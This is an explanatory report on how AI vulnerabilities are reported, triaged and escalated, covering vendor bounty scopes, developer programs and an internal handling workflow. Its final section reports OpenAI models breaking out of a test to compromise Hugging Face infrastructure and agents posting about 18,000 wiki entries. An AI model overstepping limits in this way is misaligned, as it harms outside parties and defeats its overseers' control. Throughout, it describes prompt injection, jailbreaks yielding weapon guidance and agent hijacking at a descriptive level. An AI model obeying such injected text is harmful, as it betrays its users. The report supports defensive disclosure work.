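# Reporting and escalating vulnerabilities in AI systems, with and without bug bounties

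## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system and how it gets reported

An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI model, or in the software around it, that someone can use to cause harm or break a security rule. AI companies look for these weaknesses before and after release, but they miss some. Academics, professional security testers, customers and hobbyists outside the company find many of the rest. Whoever finds one needs to reach a company that can act on it, and the company needs a way to receive the report, check it and send it to the right people. Software firms developed a process for this over several decades, and AI companies have borrowed much of it. How well it fits depends on the kind of weakness.

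People in the field do not agree on what to call the problems found in AI systems. For software in general, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, defines a vulnerability as a condition or behavior that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The CVE program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which maintains the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, uses a narrower definition, under which the weakness must damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of some component. A hiring model's tendency to mark down one group of applicants would not meet that definition, though most people would want someone to report it. Some researchers therefore prefer the word "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to anything that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone means harm, and keeps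 "incident" for an event that has already done damage. For example, a chatbot that could leak customer records has a flaw, and an actual leak would be an incident.

### Three kinds of AI vulnerability

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) sorts the weaknesses described in the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors by whether they lie in the system, the model or the product's features. With one adjustment for jailbreaks, this scheme gives three kinds of weakness.

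Some vulnerabilities in AI systems are ordinary flaws in the software around the model. A chatbot service has login pages, databases and billing like any other web service, and it can have the same bugs. If one customer can open another customer's conversations, the company has a data leak, and the model may have played no part in it.

Some vulnerabilities are flaws in how a model handles input. The best-known example is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that a model reads to make it act against its user. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarize the day's email, and one message contains hidden instructions to forward private documents to a stranger. The attack works if the assistant forwards them. Another example is model extraction, in which someone queries a model many times and uses the answers to train a copy.

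**Unwanted output.** A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for a weapon. Models also give harmful or false answers without a jailbreak. Piao and colleagues classify jailbreaks as attacks on models because the technique works on the model. For a company that receives reports, though, jailbreaks look more like harmful output. Nobody has entered another person's account, and Google, explaining why it excludes jailbreaks, notes that one only "impacts a user's own session". The harm comes later, if the user uses the answer.

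Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that a thief can steal a model by querying it or by copying the model file off a server. Practitioners tend to record both as a leaked model, although the two thefts have different causes and call for different defenses. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user. Under certain conditions, they allowed an outsider to control a session remotely and impersonate the user. The testers combined conventional software flaws with a hijacking of the agent itself, so a reviewer who looked only at the web software or only at the model would have missed part of the attack. The attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI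 deployed fixes within one business day.

### Coordinated disclosure and its vocabulary

The routine for reporting software flaws goes back to November 1988, when a self-copying program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet. Communications of the ACM recounts how officials responded by calling for a standing team to handle such emergencies. The Computer Emergency Response Team opened on November 14 at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University. Now called the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC, it has passed vulnerability reports between finders and software makers ever since. Under the usual bargain, called coordinated disclosure, the finder delays publishing and the vendor, the company that makes the product, accepts that the problem will become public. The finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor.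 Both sides then keep quiet for some time, called an embargo, while the vendor checks the report and repairs the product. Then one or both publish, so that users know what happened and can install the fix. CERT/CC defends the delay by arguing that news of a flaw without a remedy can give attackers an advantage until the remedy arrives. It avoids the older phrase "responsible disclosure" because, it explains, vendors and finders each used the phrase to accuse the other side of irresponsibility.

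Companies invite vulnerability reports mainly through disclosure programs, which publish a policy and a reporting channel but don't pay for reports, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid ones. Either may include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action over research that follows the rules. Some companies offer neither and publish only an email address.

Once a report arrives, someone has to triage it, sorting it as valid, invalid, duplicate or urgent. Triage combines two judgments that CERT/CC keeps separate, whether the report is accurate and how soon it deserves attention relative to the rest of the queue. The escalation path then determines who inside the company hears about the report, in what order and how fast, and who may decide what. A wrong answer about a train timetable might go no further than triage, while a working method for extracting weapons instructions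 might need to go the same day to an executive with the authority to switch a feature off. A pattern of reports can also lead to escalation. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, recommends formally notifying senior leadership when the same class of vulnerability keeps turning up in a company's products.

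### Four differences from an ordinary software bug

**The behavior may appear only some of the time.** Most software bugs recur given the same input and conditions, but a language model may refuse a request and then comply when asked again in the same words. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) adds that everyone expects machine learning systems to make mistakes, so a single bad output proves little. In the paper's example, a report that one junk email got past a spam filter is nearly worthless to the vendor, while a report of an easy way to get any junk email through is valuable.

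A useful AI report therefore needs to include the number of attempts and successes and identify exactly what the reporter tested. Identifying the system is difficult because companies update hosted models without showing users a version number, and the old behavior may be gone after an update. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, the access route (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location. Most reporting forms have only a field for the model's name or leave a blank box for the rest. Some vendors reject intermittent findings altogether; Piao and colleagues quote Meta's exclusion of problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". That rule keeps out noise, but it could also exclude serious attacks, because an attacker who fails can often try again. The ChatGPT Agent exploit, for example, failed about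 half the time.

**A vulnerability in an AI model may have no single line of code to fix.** Programmers can usually find and replace the code that causes a conventional bug, but a model's behavior comes out of its training. Cattell and colleagues list the possible remedies as retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Bieringer and colleagues note that the cause could lie in polluted training data, in code, or in model weights (the numbers that training produces) reused from another organization, and that proving which one was responsible may be impossible.

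Companies have used this as a reason to keep model problems out of their bounty programs. OpenAI described them as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google has called the repair of jailbreaks a long-term effort across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reject Google's argument in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers. The two positions are closer than they look, because a developer can quickly stop a known technique by putting a filter in front of a model, while the model underneath remains open to some technique nobody has tried yet. Such a fix is useful, but it stops only that attack and its near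 relatives, which is less protection than a software patch usually gives.

**One vulnerability may affect several companies' models.** Conventional software has a similar problem because many products import the same code library, but a library normally has a maintainer who can fix it. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes a case with no such maintainer. CERT/CC had published a notice that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, are vulnerable to deliberately misleading inputs, including classifiers for images. The method's inventors could not fix other people's products, and nobody had a list of the products that used it.

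Chatbots present a milder form of the difficulty. The major developers are few and easy to name, but thousands of other companies build on their models, and a person who finds a flaw in a shop's AI assistant may not know whose model it uses. Longpre and colleagues use "universal flaw" for a weakness that affects many AI systems. A "universal jailbreak" works across a wide range of blocked requests, but possibly on only one model. A jailbreak that is universal in both senses is the worst case for a reporter, who may have to notify every affected developer separately. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes universal jailbreaks in leading models as coordination problems rather than one vendor's bugs.

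**The report itself may contain dangerous material.** To show that a jailbreak works, a reporter normally supplies the prompt and the model's answer. If the answer explains how to build a chemical weapon, every inbox and ticketing system that stores the report holds a copy. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in October 2025, the screenshots were sent with the weapon guidance redacted. Proof of a software bug is also dangerous, but much less so once users install the patch. Weapon instructions remain dangerous even after the developer blocks the prompt that produced them.

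Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing or submitting sexual images of children as evidence, whether real or synthetic, may be a crime whatever the reporter's intentions. Few of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed gave any guidance about this. The reporting form they built asks about such material at the start and, if there is any, directs the person to the proper authorities instead of taking the report.

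### Whether AI flaws need their own process

Before chatbots became popular, people were already debating whether to treat machine learning flaws like conventional software vulnerabilities. A Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, recommended applying existing cybersecurity policies to machine learning. Spring and Householder (2021), both of CERT/CC, considered what would have to change at each stage from discovery to response if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, held that machine learning vulnerabilities were often fundamentally different from conventional ones. Practice also varied. Cattell and colleagues recount that a weakness in the security company Proofpoint's machine learning system received a CVE identifier, while one in Cylance's malware detector received a notice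 from CERT/CC but no identifier.

People who hold that AI security is just security judge a flaw by its result. Piao and colleagues, who set out both positions, compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old way of sneaking commands into a database through an input field. If either one exposes customer data, the vendor has the same duty to fix it. On this view, what's new is what the public expects. People expect a chatbot to refuse to write an abusive letter, though nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct one. A practical argument is that the existing system for reporting software flaws already has trained staff, a shared catalogue and an independent coordinator. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how CERT/CC can use that system to alert every affected vendor to an AI flaw.

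The case for a separate process is strongest where nobody has written down what the model should do. Cattell and colleagues use Facebook's content moderation as an example. An outsider could collect wrong decisions that look damning but fall within the system's normal error rate, and Facebook could dismiss a valid complaint by citing statistics that no outsider can check. The researchers propose "coordinated flaw disclosure", in which developers would publish each model's intended purpose and limits, and unexpected behavior outside them would count as a flaw. An independent panel would settle disputes.

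Bieringer and colleagues go further and say that adapting existing processes is "doomed to fail". They argue that nearly all models are open to attacks that researchers have already described, so reports should concentrate on which attacks people actually use. They suggest that organizations pool harmful inputs and release them in batches where no fix exists. Yet their proposals sound more like adaptation than replacement, because they class five of the eight shortcomings they identify as simple, and several of their remedies amount to collecting more information and reusing documents that AI developers already produce.

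Slow or missing fixes are also a weaker argument for separation than they seem, because CERT/CC has long coordinated disclosure for internet-connected devices whose repair may require physical replacement, if it happens at all. The harder problem is agreeing that something has gone wrong. Everyone agrees about a data leak. A jailbreak can be judged against the developer's own list of forbidden output, then handled through the usual private report, fix and publication, with extra care over what the report contains. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, take a similar view and endorse bounty programs for bypasses of AI safeguards by analogy with ordinary vulnerability disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise want an independent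 body for jailbreaks, modeled on CERT/CC. Often no such standard exists for bias and false answers, and the published purpose and the independent panel would fill that gap.

A company that sets up two processes will still receive reports of attacks that belong in both. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberate simplification, sending conventional bug reports to software engineers and AI ones to data scientists, but the ChatGPT Agent exploit would have needed both groups.

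## Deciding what outsiders may report and where they send it

A company has to tell outsiders which reports it wants and where to send them. The scope defines which products people may test and which weaknesses the company will consider. The channel might be a web form, an email address, a feedback button inside the product, or a page on HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which host reporting programs for other companies. A company may exclude jailbreaks from its security program but still want to hear about them elsewhere, so "out of scope" can mean either "send this to another team" or "don't send this".

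### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues examined how AI vendors decide what outsiders may report and where they send it. They compiled a list of 264 companies from the product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes in nine AI-related categories. The sample includes makers of leading models, generative AI apps and tools for training models, but excludes companies that only put a chatbot on their website or sell AI consulting. For each vendor, the researchers looked for a reporting policy on the main bounty platforms, through search engines, on the company's site and in its security.txt file, which websites publish to tell researchers whom to contact.

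The researchers found that 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty and 16% ran an unpaid disclosure program. Another 21 vendors, or 8%, gave only a contact address or similar channel with a few lines of text. The remaining 96, or 36%, had no reporting channel. The researchers may have missed some channels, but a person with a flaw to report would probably miss them too. Most of the vendors without a channel made less famous products. Among model providers, 8% lacked a channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data science and machine learning platforms.

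Piao and colleagues then sorted the vendors by their stance on AI vulnerabilities and classed 46 of them as proactive. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain what they want. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or attack types to an ordinary policy, usually as a list without explanation. The other eight, which included OpenAI at the time, exclude AI issues from their main program but offer an unpaid way to report them.

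The largest group, 115 vendors, accepts vulnerability reports but has policies that do not address AI vulnerabilities. Some of these vendors act on AI reports anyway. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy does not mention such attacks. Forty-nine of the 115 vendors use hosting platforms that have added AI categories to their submission forms, so a reporter can select an AI category without knowing whether the vendor wants the report.

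The remaining 103 vendors are "restrictive", a label that covers 96 companies with no reporting channel and only seven that reject AI reports in writing. One of those seven, the digital bank Nubank, describes its exclusion as temporary.

About a fifth of the vendors mention AI in their policies. The table shows Piao and colleagues' count of how often those policies put five kinds of weakness in or out of scope. Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact.

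| Weakness | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

With so few vendors, a change of policy at two or three would move the percentages a lot. The order still makes sense. Nine policies listed unauthorized access to data as in scope and none excluded it, and model extraction threatens the vendor's own property. Vendors were less likely to accept reports of harm in what the model writes.

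Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the reported incidents involving these vendors, yet only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such problems. The incident database relies on press coverage and public submissions, which favor visible failures over those fixed quietly, so these problems' true share of incidents may be lower.

Scopes also change quickly. In archived policies, the researchers found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, more than half of them about scope and eligibility. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI systems. Asana, a project management software company, began accepting prompt injection reports in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Google and OpenAI have opened new programs since the survey ended.

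### The reasons vendors give for exclusions

Seven vendors in the survey said that the behavior they exclude is expected. Skyscanner, a travel search company, called some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a more careful version of this argument: a security bug is a loophole to close, while an abuse risk often comes with a feature that the company wants to keep, so the remedy is to limit misuse at scale. For example, a model that can write persuasive emails can also write persuasive scams. The argument works for weaknesses that a company has knowingly accepted, such as occasional false answers, but not when a model complies with a request it was trained to refuse, because the company did not expect that.

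Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and four others accepted the risk as low. Lack of impact is a good reason to reject trivial reports, such as OpenAI's (2026) example of a jailbreak that produces only rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. But some vendors consider only security impact. Asana, for example, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". Under that test, a bug must harm someone's account, data or system, so a jailbreak that yields working weapon instructions would count as harmless. A company can still require impact but include other kinds of harm, as OpenAI does when it asks for "plausible and material harm" in some reports about its agents.

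Another five vendors exclude what they cannot reproduce. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, write that Google staff sometimes could not reproduce a behavior even from a well-written report with a clear video. When that happens, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the reporter did, or the behavior occurs only once in a hundred tries.

A minimum success rate is fairer than a blanket exclusion because the reporter and the company can both measure it. OpenAI requires that a prompt injection work at least 50% of the time. That threshold makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger, since an attacker who sends hidden instructions to 10,000 AI assistants and succeeds 1% of the time hijacks 100 of them.

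Only two vendors, one of them OpenAI, argued that the problem cannot be patched. This is a weak reason to refuse a report, because a company that can't remove a weakness still needs to know about it so that it can watch for attacks, warn customers or withdraw a feature. OpenAI seems to have agreed. In its 2024 bounty rules, it refused to pay for these reports or take them through the bounty, but it directed people to a feedback form and explained that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

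### Google's argument against a jailbreak program

Google gives the fullest defense of excluding jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox argue that the impact of a jailbreak that stays within the user's own session is difficult to judge. They add that Google rewards the first person to report a bug, but it is difficult to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so stopping them all might be impossible. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, argue for reporting content problems through the product's feedback button because it records details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and plan training across the whole model.

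Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools. A thumbs-down let them label an answer as unsafe or as a harmful action, but Google did not acknowledge the report or let them track it. A second form, for unlawful content, came with a notice that filing it did not guarantee action. Neither form had a place to describe how a jailbreak works, as opposed to what the model said on one occasion.

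Google's point about metadata is a good one for an ordinary user who gets a bad answer and doesn't know which model version produced it. It is weaker for a researcher whose technique works on hundreds of requests, because Google mainly needs the technique. A better form could collect both the metadata and the technique. The duplicate problem matters mostly when a company pays the first reporter, so it is an argument against a bounty, and an unpaid inbox could do without the rule.

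The other two objections are harder to answer, but a company can partly address them by narrowing what it asks for. OpenAI (2026) restricts one of its programs to universal jailbreaks that defeat a predefined biosafety challenge. A fixed challenge gives reviewers a definite result to check and excludes the many minor tricks. New jailbreaks can still appear after each fix, but finding the broadest ones early is still useful. Google has also left the question open. Brown and Jaycox wrote that it planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to find ways of classifying their impact and recognizing duplicates.

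### How the main developers divide reports

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared the bounty programs of nine AI companies, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table combines its findings on Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) with other accounts of the largest developers' rules.

| Developer | Security weaknesses | Jailbreaks and harmful answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
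| OpenAI | Security program for unauthorized access; Safety program for hijacked agents and platform abuse | Private program for universal biological jailbreaks; other channels for the rest | OpenAI; OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Private bounty | Private bounty for biological jailbreaks; open, unpaid program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Future of Life Institute; Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| Google | AI Vulnerability Reward Program, with a separate program for Google Cloud | Feedback inside the product | Kotsovinos and Flynn; Future of Life Institute |
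| Meta | Bounty for privacy and security issues, including extraction of training data | Excluded from the bounty | Future of Life Institute; Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| Microsoft | AI weaknesses accepted, with their own severity table | Not specified in the survey | Piao and colleagues |
| SpaceXAI | Bounty for flaws in login, permissions, data protection and infrastructure | A safety email address | Future of Life Institute; Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

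These companies largely agree on how to treat ordinary security flaws but differ on jailbreaks, and Anthropic's rules also depend on the jailbreak's subject. A researcher with a biological jailbreak has to join a private program and sign a confidentiality agreement, while anyone may report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the size of the risk. Anthropic opened the cyber program after the US government reportedly forced Fable 5 offline over its hacking abilities, and the company then had a strong incentive to show that it could handle such reports.

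At SpaceXAI, security reports seem to get much more attention than safety reports. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company usually triages security reports within about a day and resolves them within about three weeks. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the safety address in October 2025, he received only an automated reply. That is one person's experience, but a working channel should have caught a report that serious.

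Microsoft defines its terms more fully than most vendors. Piao and colleagues found that it had made more AI-specific policy updates than any other vendor, mainly to how it evaluates and rewards reports. It also describes attack types in plain words, defining an adversarial perturbation, for example, as an input that reliably makes a model produce a highly unexpected output.

The Safety Index praises Meta in its summary because its "bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors", but its detailed comparison describes Meta's AI program as restricted to privacy and security. The detailed entry is probably correct, since it is more specific and fits Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account. For OpenAI, the comparison lists only the biological program and omits the Safety Bug Bounty, which opened more than two months before the evidence cutoff.

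The Future of Life Institute found no public bounty at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, though a company without a bounty may still accept unpaid reports. Its panel gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. Bug bounties are one of six indicators used for those grades, and each reviewer chose how much weight to give each one, so the grades are weak evidence of how well a company handles reports.

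### OpenAI's division between security and safety

OpenAI has changed its position more than most. Its 2024 rules excluded reports about the content of prompts and responses unless they had a further, verifiable security impact. In its July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI only with a one-off offer of early model access for safety researchers. OpenAI now runs two public programs and a private one.

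OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty accepts reports of flaws that let someone reach features, data or functions without permission. OpenAI's policy for assigning CVE identifiers uses the CVE program's narrow definition of a vulnerability, and OpenAI (2025) directs reports of jailbreaks and hallucinations to "dedicated channels".

OpenAI opened the Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that pose a real risk of harm but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. The main category is agents, AI products that take actions for a user. Outsiders can report cases where an attacker's text can hijack someone's agent and make it leak information or do something harmful. The program also accepts reports of agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, models that reveal proprietary information about their reasoning, and ways to evade account bans or controls against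 automation. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the program also covers the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services.

If hidden text on a web page makes a user's browser agent send private files to a stranger, the report belongs in OpenAI's Safety program. If a researcher opens another customer's files by altering a web request, the report belongs in the Security program. A way around an account ban goes to Safety, although many people would call it a security problem. The boundary is hard to guess, so staff from both programs triage submissions and can move a report from one to the other, as a mixed attack like the ChatGPT Agent exploit would need.

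Neither of OpenAI's public programs covers jailbreaks as such. OpenAI has a private program for universal biological jailbreaks, which began as a series of limited campaigns and became permanent in July 2026. OpenAI chooses participants from applicants, who must sign a confidentiality agreement. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons therefore has no program that clearly covers it. The Safety program can make exceptions for flaws that offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". But OpenAI used to argue that model problems have no such discrete fix, so a reporter can't count on an exception. Otherwise, the reporter can wait for a campaign on the right subject or use a general feedback channel.

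### What to publish, and when to revise it

A usable scope statement describes situations, because an attack's name gives little indication of who gets hurt. Google (2023) published a good example when it first extended its rewards to generative AI, listing attack scenarios and marking each one in or out of scope. A prompt injection was in scope if the victim couldn't see it and it changed the victim's account or property. Extracting the hidden instructions that a product gives its model was in scope only if they contained sensitive information. A jailbreak in the user's own session was out of scope, and Google pointed people to another channel for it. Reporters could usually tell from the list whether a finding was in scope before writing it up.

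The statement should also name the products and models that people may test, and mention any that belong to a different program, as Google's cloud products do. If the company requires a success rate, it should state the rate and how to measure it. Each exclusion should come with a reason and another place to send the report, or a statement that the company doesn't want it. Severe cases need an exception, because no list will anticipate all of them. The company should also set limits on testing. OpenAI's 2024 rules required researchers to use only their own accounts and to stop as soon as they reached somebody else's data.

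The contact page can be short. OpenAI's security.txt file contains links to its reporting platform and policy, an encryption key, and an email address for people who prefer to write directly. A good page also tells reporters when to expect an answer; OpenAI aims to acknowledge security reports within three business days. For AI products, the reporting form needs fields that identify the exact system and enough space to describe a method. It should warn people not to paste in dangerous output before they know how the company wants to receive it.

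Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on another developer's model either forward relevant reports to that developer or name the AI services they use and direct researchers to the right policies.

Many vendors publish much less than this. Among policies that mention AI, 88% define what is in scope and 65% include a commitment on how the vendor will respond. Among policies that don't mention AI, the figures are 49% and 31%.

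The clearest sign that a scope is failing is a steady flow of reports about things the company has excluded. Brown and Jaycox observed this in the first year of Google's program, when many researchers found problems in areas Google had ruled out. Two Google engineering managers later conceded, in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, that the scope "wasn't always clear", and Google put its AI rules into a single program. OpenAI's 2024 rules surrounded the section on model issues with warnings in capital letters to stop and read it, presumably because many people had been skipping it.

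A company can also compare how often its AI reports lead to a fix with the rate for its other reports. In Google's first year, about one in six of more than 140 generative AI reports led to a fix, close to the rate across its wider reward program. A much lower rate for AI reports might have meant that Google was inviting the wrong reports or explaining its rules badly. Frequent transfers between two programs suggest that reporters can't tell which one to use. If engineers keep fixing problems that the policy never mentions, as Cursor's did, the policy is out of date. A long gap since the last update is another clue. According to the Future of Life Institute, SpaceXAI had last updated its bounty program in March 2025, more than a year before the institute's comparison.

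Some reporting failures never appear in the company's records because the reporter gives up or takes the finding elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave often had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams before anyone noticed their findings. Most researchers have no such contacts, and many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead.

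## Handling a report inside the company, from receipt to fix

Several groups have to act before a company can fix a reported vulnerability, and they often answer to different executives. Security staff know how to manage a case, safety staff know what the model should refuse, and only the model trainers can change how it behaves. The escalation path coordinates their work.

Two documents describe how a software company can handle a report from receipt to fix. *Information technology* (2020), the international standard ISO/IEC 30111, divides the work into preparation, receipt, verification, development of a fix, release and follow-up. The *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Services Framework* (2020), from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, describes much the same process in more detail. A PSIRT is the team that handles flaws in a company's products.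 Both documents predate ChatGPT, so an AI company has to adapt them.

FIRST describes two kinds of response team, a central team with its own engineers and a small core team that relies on product engineers elsewhere in the company. Even a large response team at an AI developer will probably depend on other departments, because few security engineers can retrain a model. FIRST warns that a small core team does not control the people who write its fixes, and advises response teams to report to an executive who can back their authority. An AI developer's response team will need that backing when it asks a training team to interrupt its work.

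The table gives one workable division of the work at an AI company, adapted from the two documents.

| Step | Who acts | What they may decide alone | What sends the case higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Security response team | Open a case and limit who can read it | No human reply within one business day |
| Reproduction | Response team, with safety or product specialists | Run more tries, ask for details | Signs of real attacks |
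| Owner | Response team lead | Name the owner | Two teams refuse the case |
| Severity rating | Response and safety teams | Set any rating below the top one | A top rating, or a dispute |
| Notice to senior staff | Response team lead | Call the executive on duty, day or night | Harm to users, or imminent publication |
| Interim mitigation | Product and safety teams | Block a pattern or restrict a tool for a few days | Withdrawal of a feature or model |
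| Lasting fix | Product engineers or model trainers | Choose the technical method | A missed deadline, or a lasting loss of function |
| Retest | Response team, quality testers, reporter | Reject the fix | A second failed fix |
| Reply to the reporter | Response team, with legal advice | Explain the result | The reporter disputes it |
| Record | Response team | Close a fixed case | Closing a valid case without a fix |

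An invented case shows how the steps fit together. A company sells an AI assistant that can read a customer's files and send email. At 9:00 on a Monday, a researcher reports that hidden text in a shared document can make the assistant email one of the customer's other files to a stranger. The attack worked in seven of her ten attempts, all on her own test accounts.

### Acknowledgment

FIRST advises teams to acknowledge a report before they analyze it, because the analysis may be slow. The first reply should include a case number. FIRST also tells teams to watch general inboxes and the company's social media accounts, since some reporters never find the official form. The two British agencies that endorsed bounties for safeguard bypasses also want reports to have unique IDs so that staff can track and reproduce them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They warn that triage can take a lot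 of staff time.

Response teams routinely open files from strangers, which makes them easy to attack, so FIRST recommends handling reports in an isolated environment. Prompt injection reports add a new risk because they usually contain the injection. If the company uses an AI model to sort its inbox, the injection may reach a model that can read every other report. A model used for sorting should therefore have no tools and no access to other cases.

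Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report to xAI, which drew only an automated reply, failed at this first step. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance for a highly destructive chemical weapon. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI's staff missed the email, dismissed it or fixed the problem without answering. A simple safeguard is a timer that alerts the team lead, and then an executive, if no person has opened the report by a set time. An automated reply should not stop the timer.

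In the hypothetical case, the responder on duty opens the report at 9:20 and sends the researcher a case number. The responder restricts the report to the people working on the case and asks the researcher which version of the assistant she used.

### Reproduction

The response team next tries to reproduce the flaw. It may lack the expertise, so FIRST suggests agreeing in advance with product teams on who will help at short notice. Staff should also look for variants of the flaw and for other products that share it.

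*ISO/IEC 30111:2013 Information Technology*, PlaxidityX's summary of the standard's earlier edition, lists the reasons a case can end here: staff could not reproduce the bug, it was already on file, it was not a security bug, or it affected an obsolete product or another company's software. Two of these reasons can mislead an AI company. Many jailbreaks are not security bugs in the usual sense, so staff should pass them to the safety team and keep the case open. And whether staff can reproduce a flaw that works only some of the time depends partly on luck.

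Suppose a company accepts a flaw only if it works at least 5 times in 10 tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of exactly *k* successes is C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the ten tries. Adding the terms for *k* = 5 through 10 gives the chance of passing. For a flaw that truly works 60% of the time, the six terms are about 0.201, 0.251, 0.215, 0.121, 0.040 and 0.006, which add up to 0.83, so the company would wrongly reject it about one time in six. A flaw that works 20% of the time would pass about 3% of the time.

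| True success rate | Chance of at least 5 successes in 10 tries | Chance of at least 50 successes in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 80% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

OpenAI requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time, but its announcement of the rule does not specify a number of tries. With only ten tries, a flaw that works 40% of the time would wrongly pass more than a third of the time, so two people who reported the same flaw could get different answers. A hundred tries would separate 40% from 60% quite reliably, though no number of tries can reliably show whether a flaw that works exactly half the time meets the requirement. Staff can save effort by starting with ten tries and running more only if about half succeed.

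These figures assume that every try has the same chance of success. Staff should start a new conversation for each try and use the same model version, settings and tools as the reporter.

A company should also decide whether a flaw is real separately from whether it meets the threshold for a reward. An attack that works 20% of the time will succeed at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time. Staff who try it ten times and close the case as "not reproduced" will therefore usually have seen it work. The safety team needs to know about the flaw even if the reporter doesn't qualify for a reward.

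At the invented company, staff test with dummy files and get 6 successes in the first 10 tries. Because that is close to the threshold, they run 40 more and finish at 11:30 with 31 successes in 50, or 62%. The phone app has the same flaw.

### Assignment, rating and notice to senior staff

One person should own the case even when several teams work on it. Under ISO/IEC 30111, as Fluid Attacks describes it, the response team notifies the product division, the two develop a fix together, and customer support sends the advisories. An AI company also has to involve the safety team and the model trainers, which creates more handoffs where a report can get lost. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to use personal contacts to get past this step. If two teams each say a case belongs to the other, the response team lead should assign it immediately, before the disagreement is settled.

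The choice of team can also determine which rules apply. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a separate incident, OpenAI agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach through conventional incident response, with public disclosure the next day. It treated the wiki posts as misalignment, meaning model behavior its developer did not intend, and handled them as research. OpenAI usually reports such findings in research publications, which have no emergency deadline. It has since said it is "past time" to set standards for sharing such events. A better rule would send a case to incident response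 whenever someone outside the company is affected, whichever team studies the cause.

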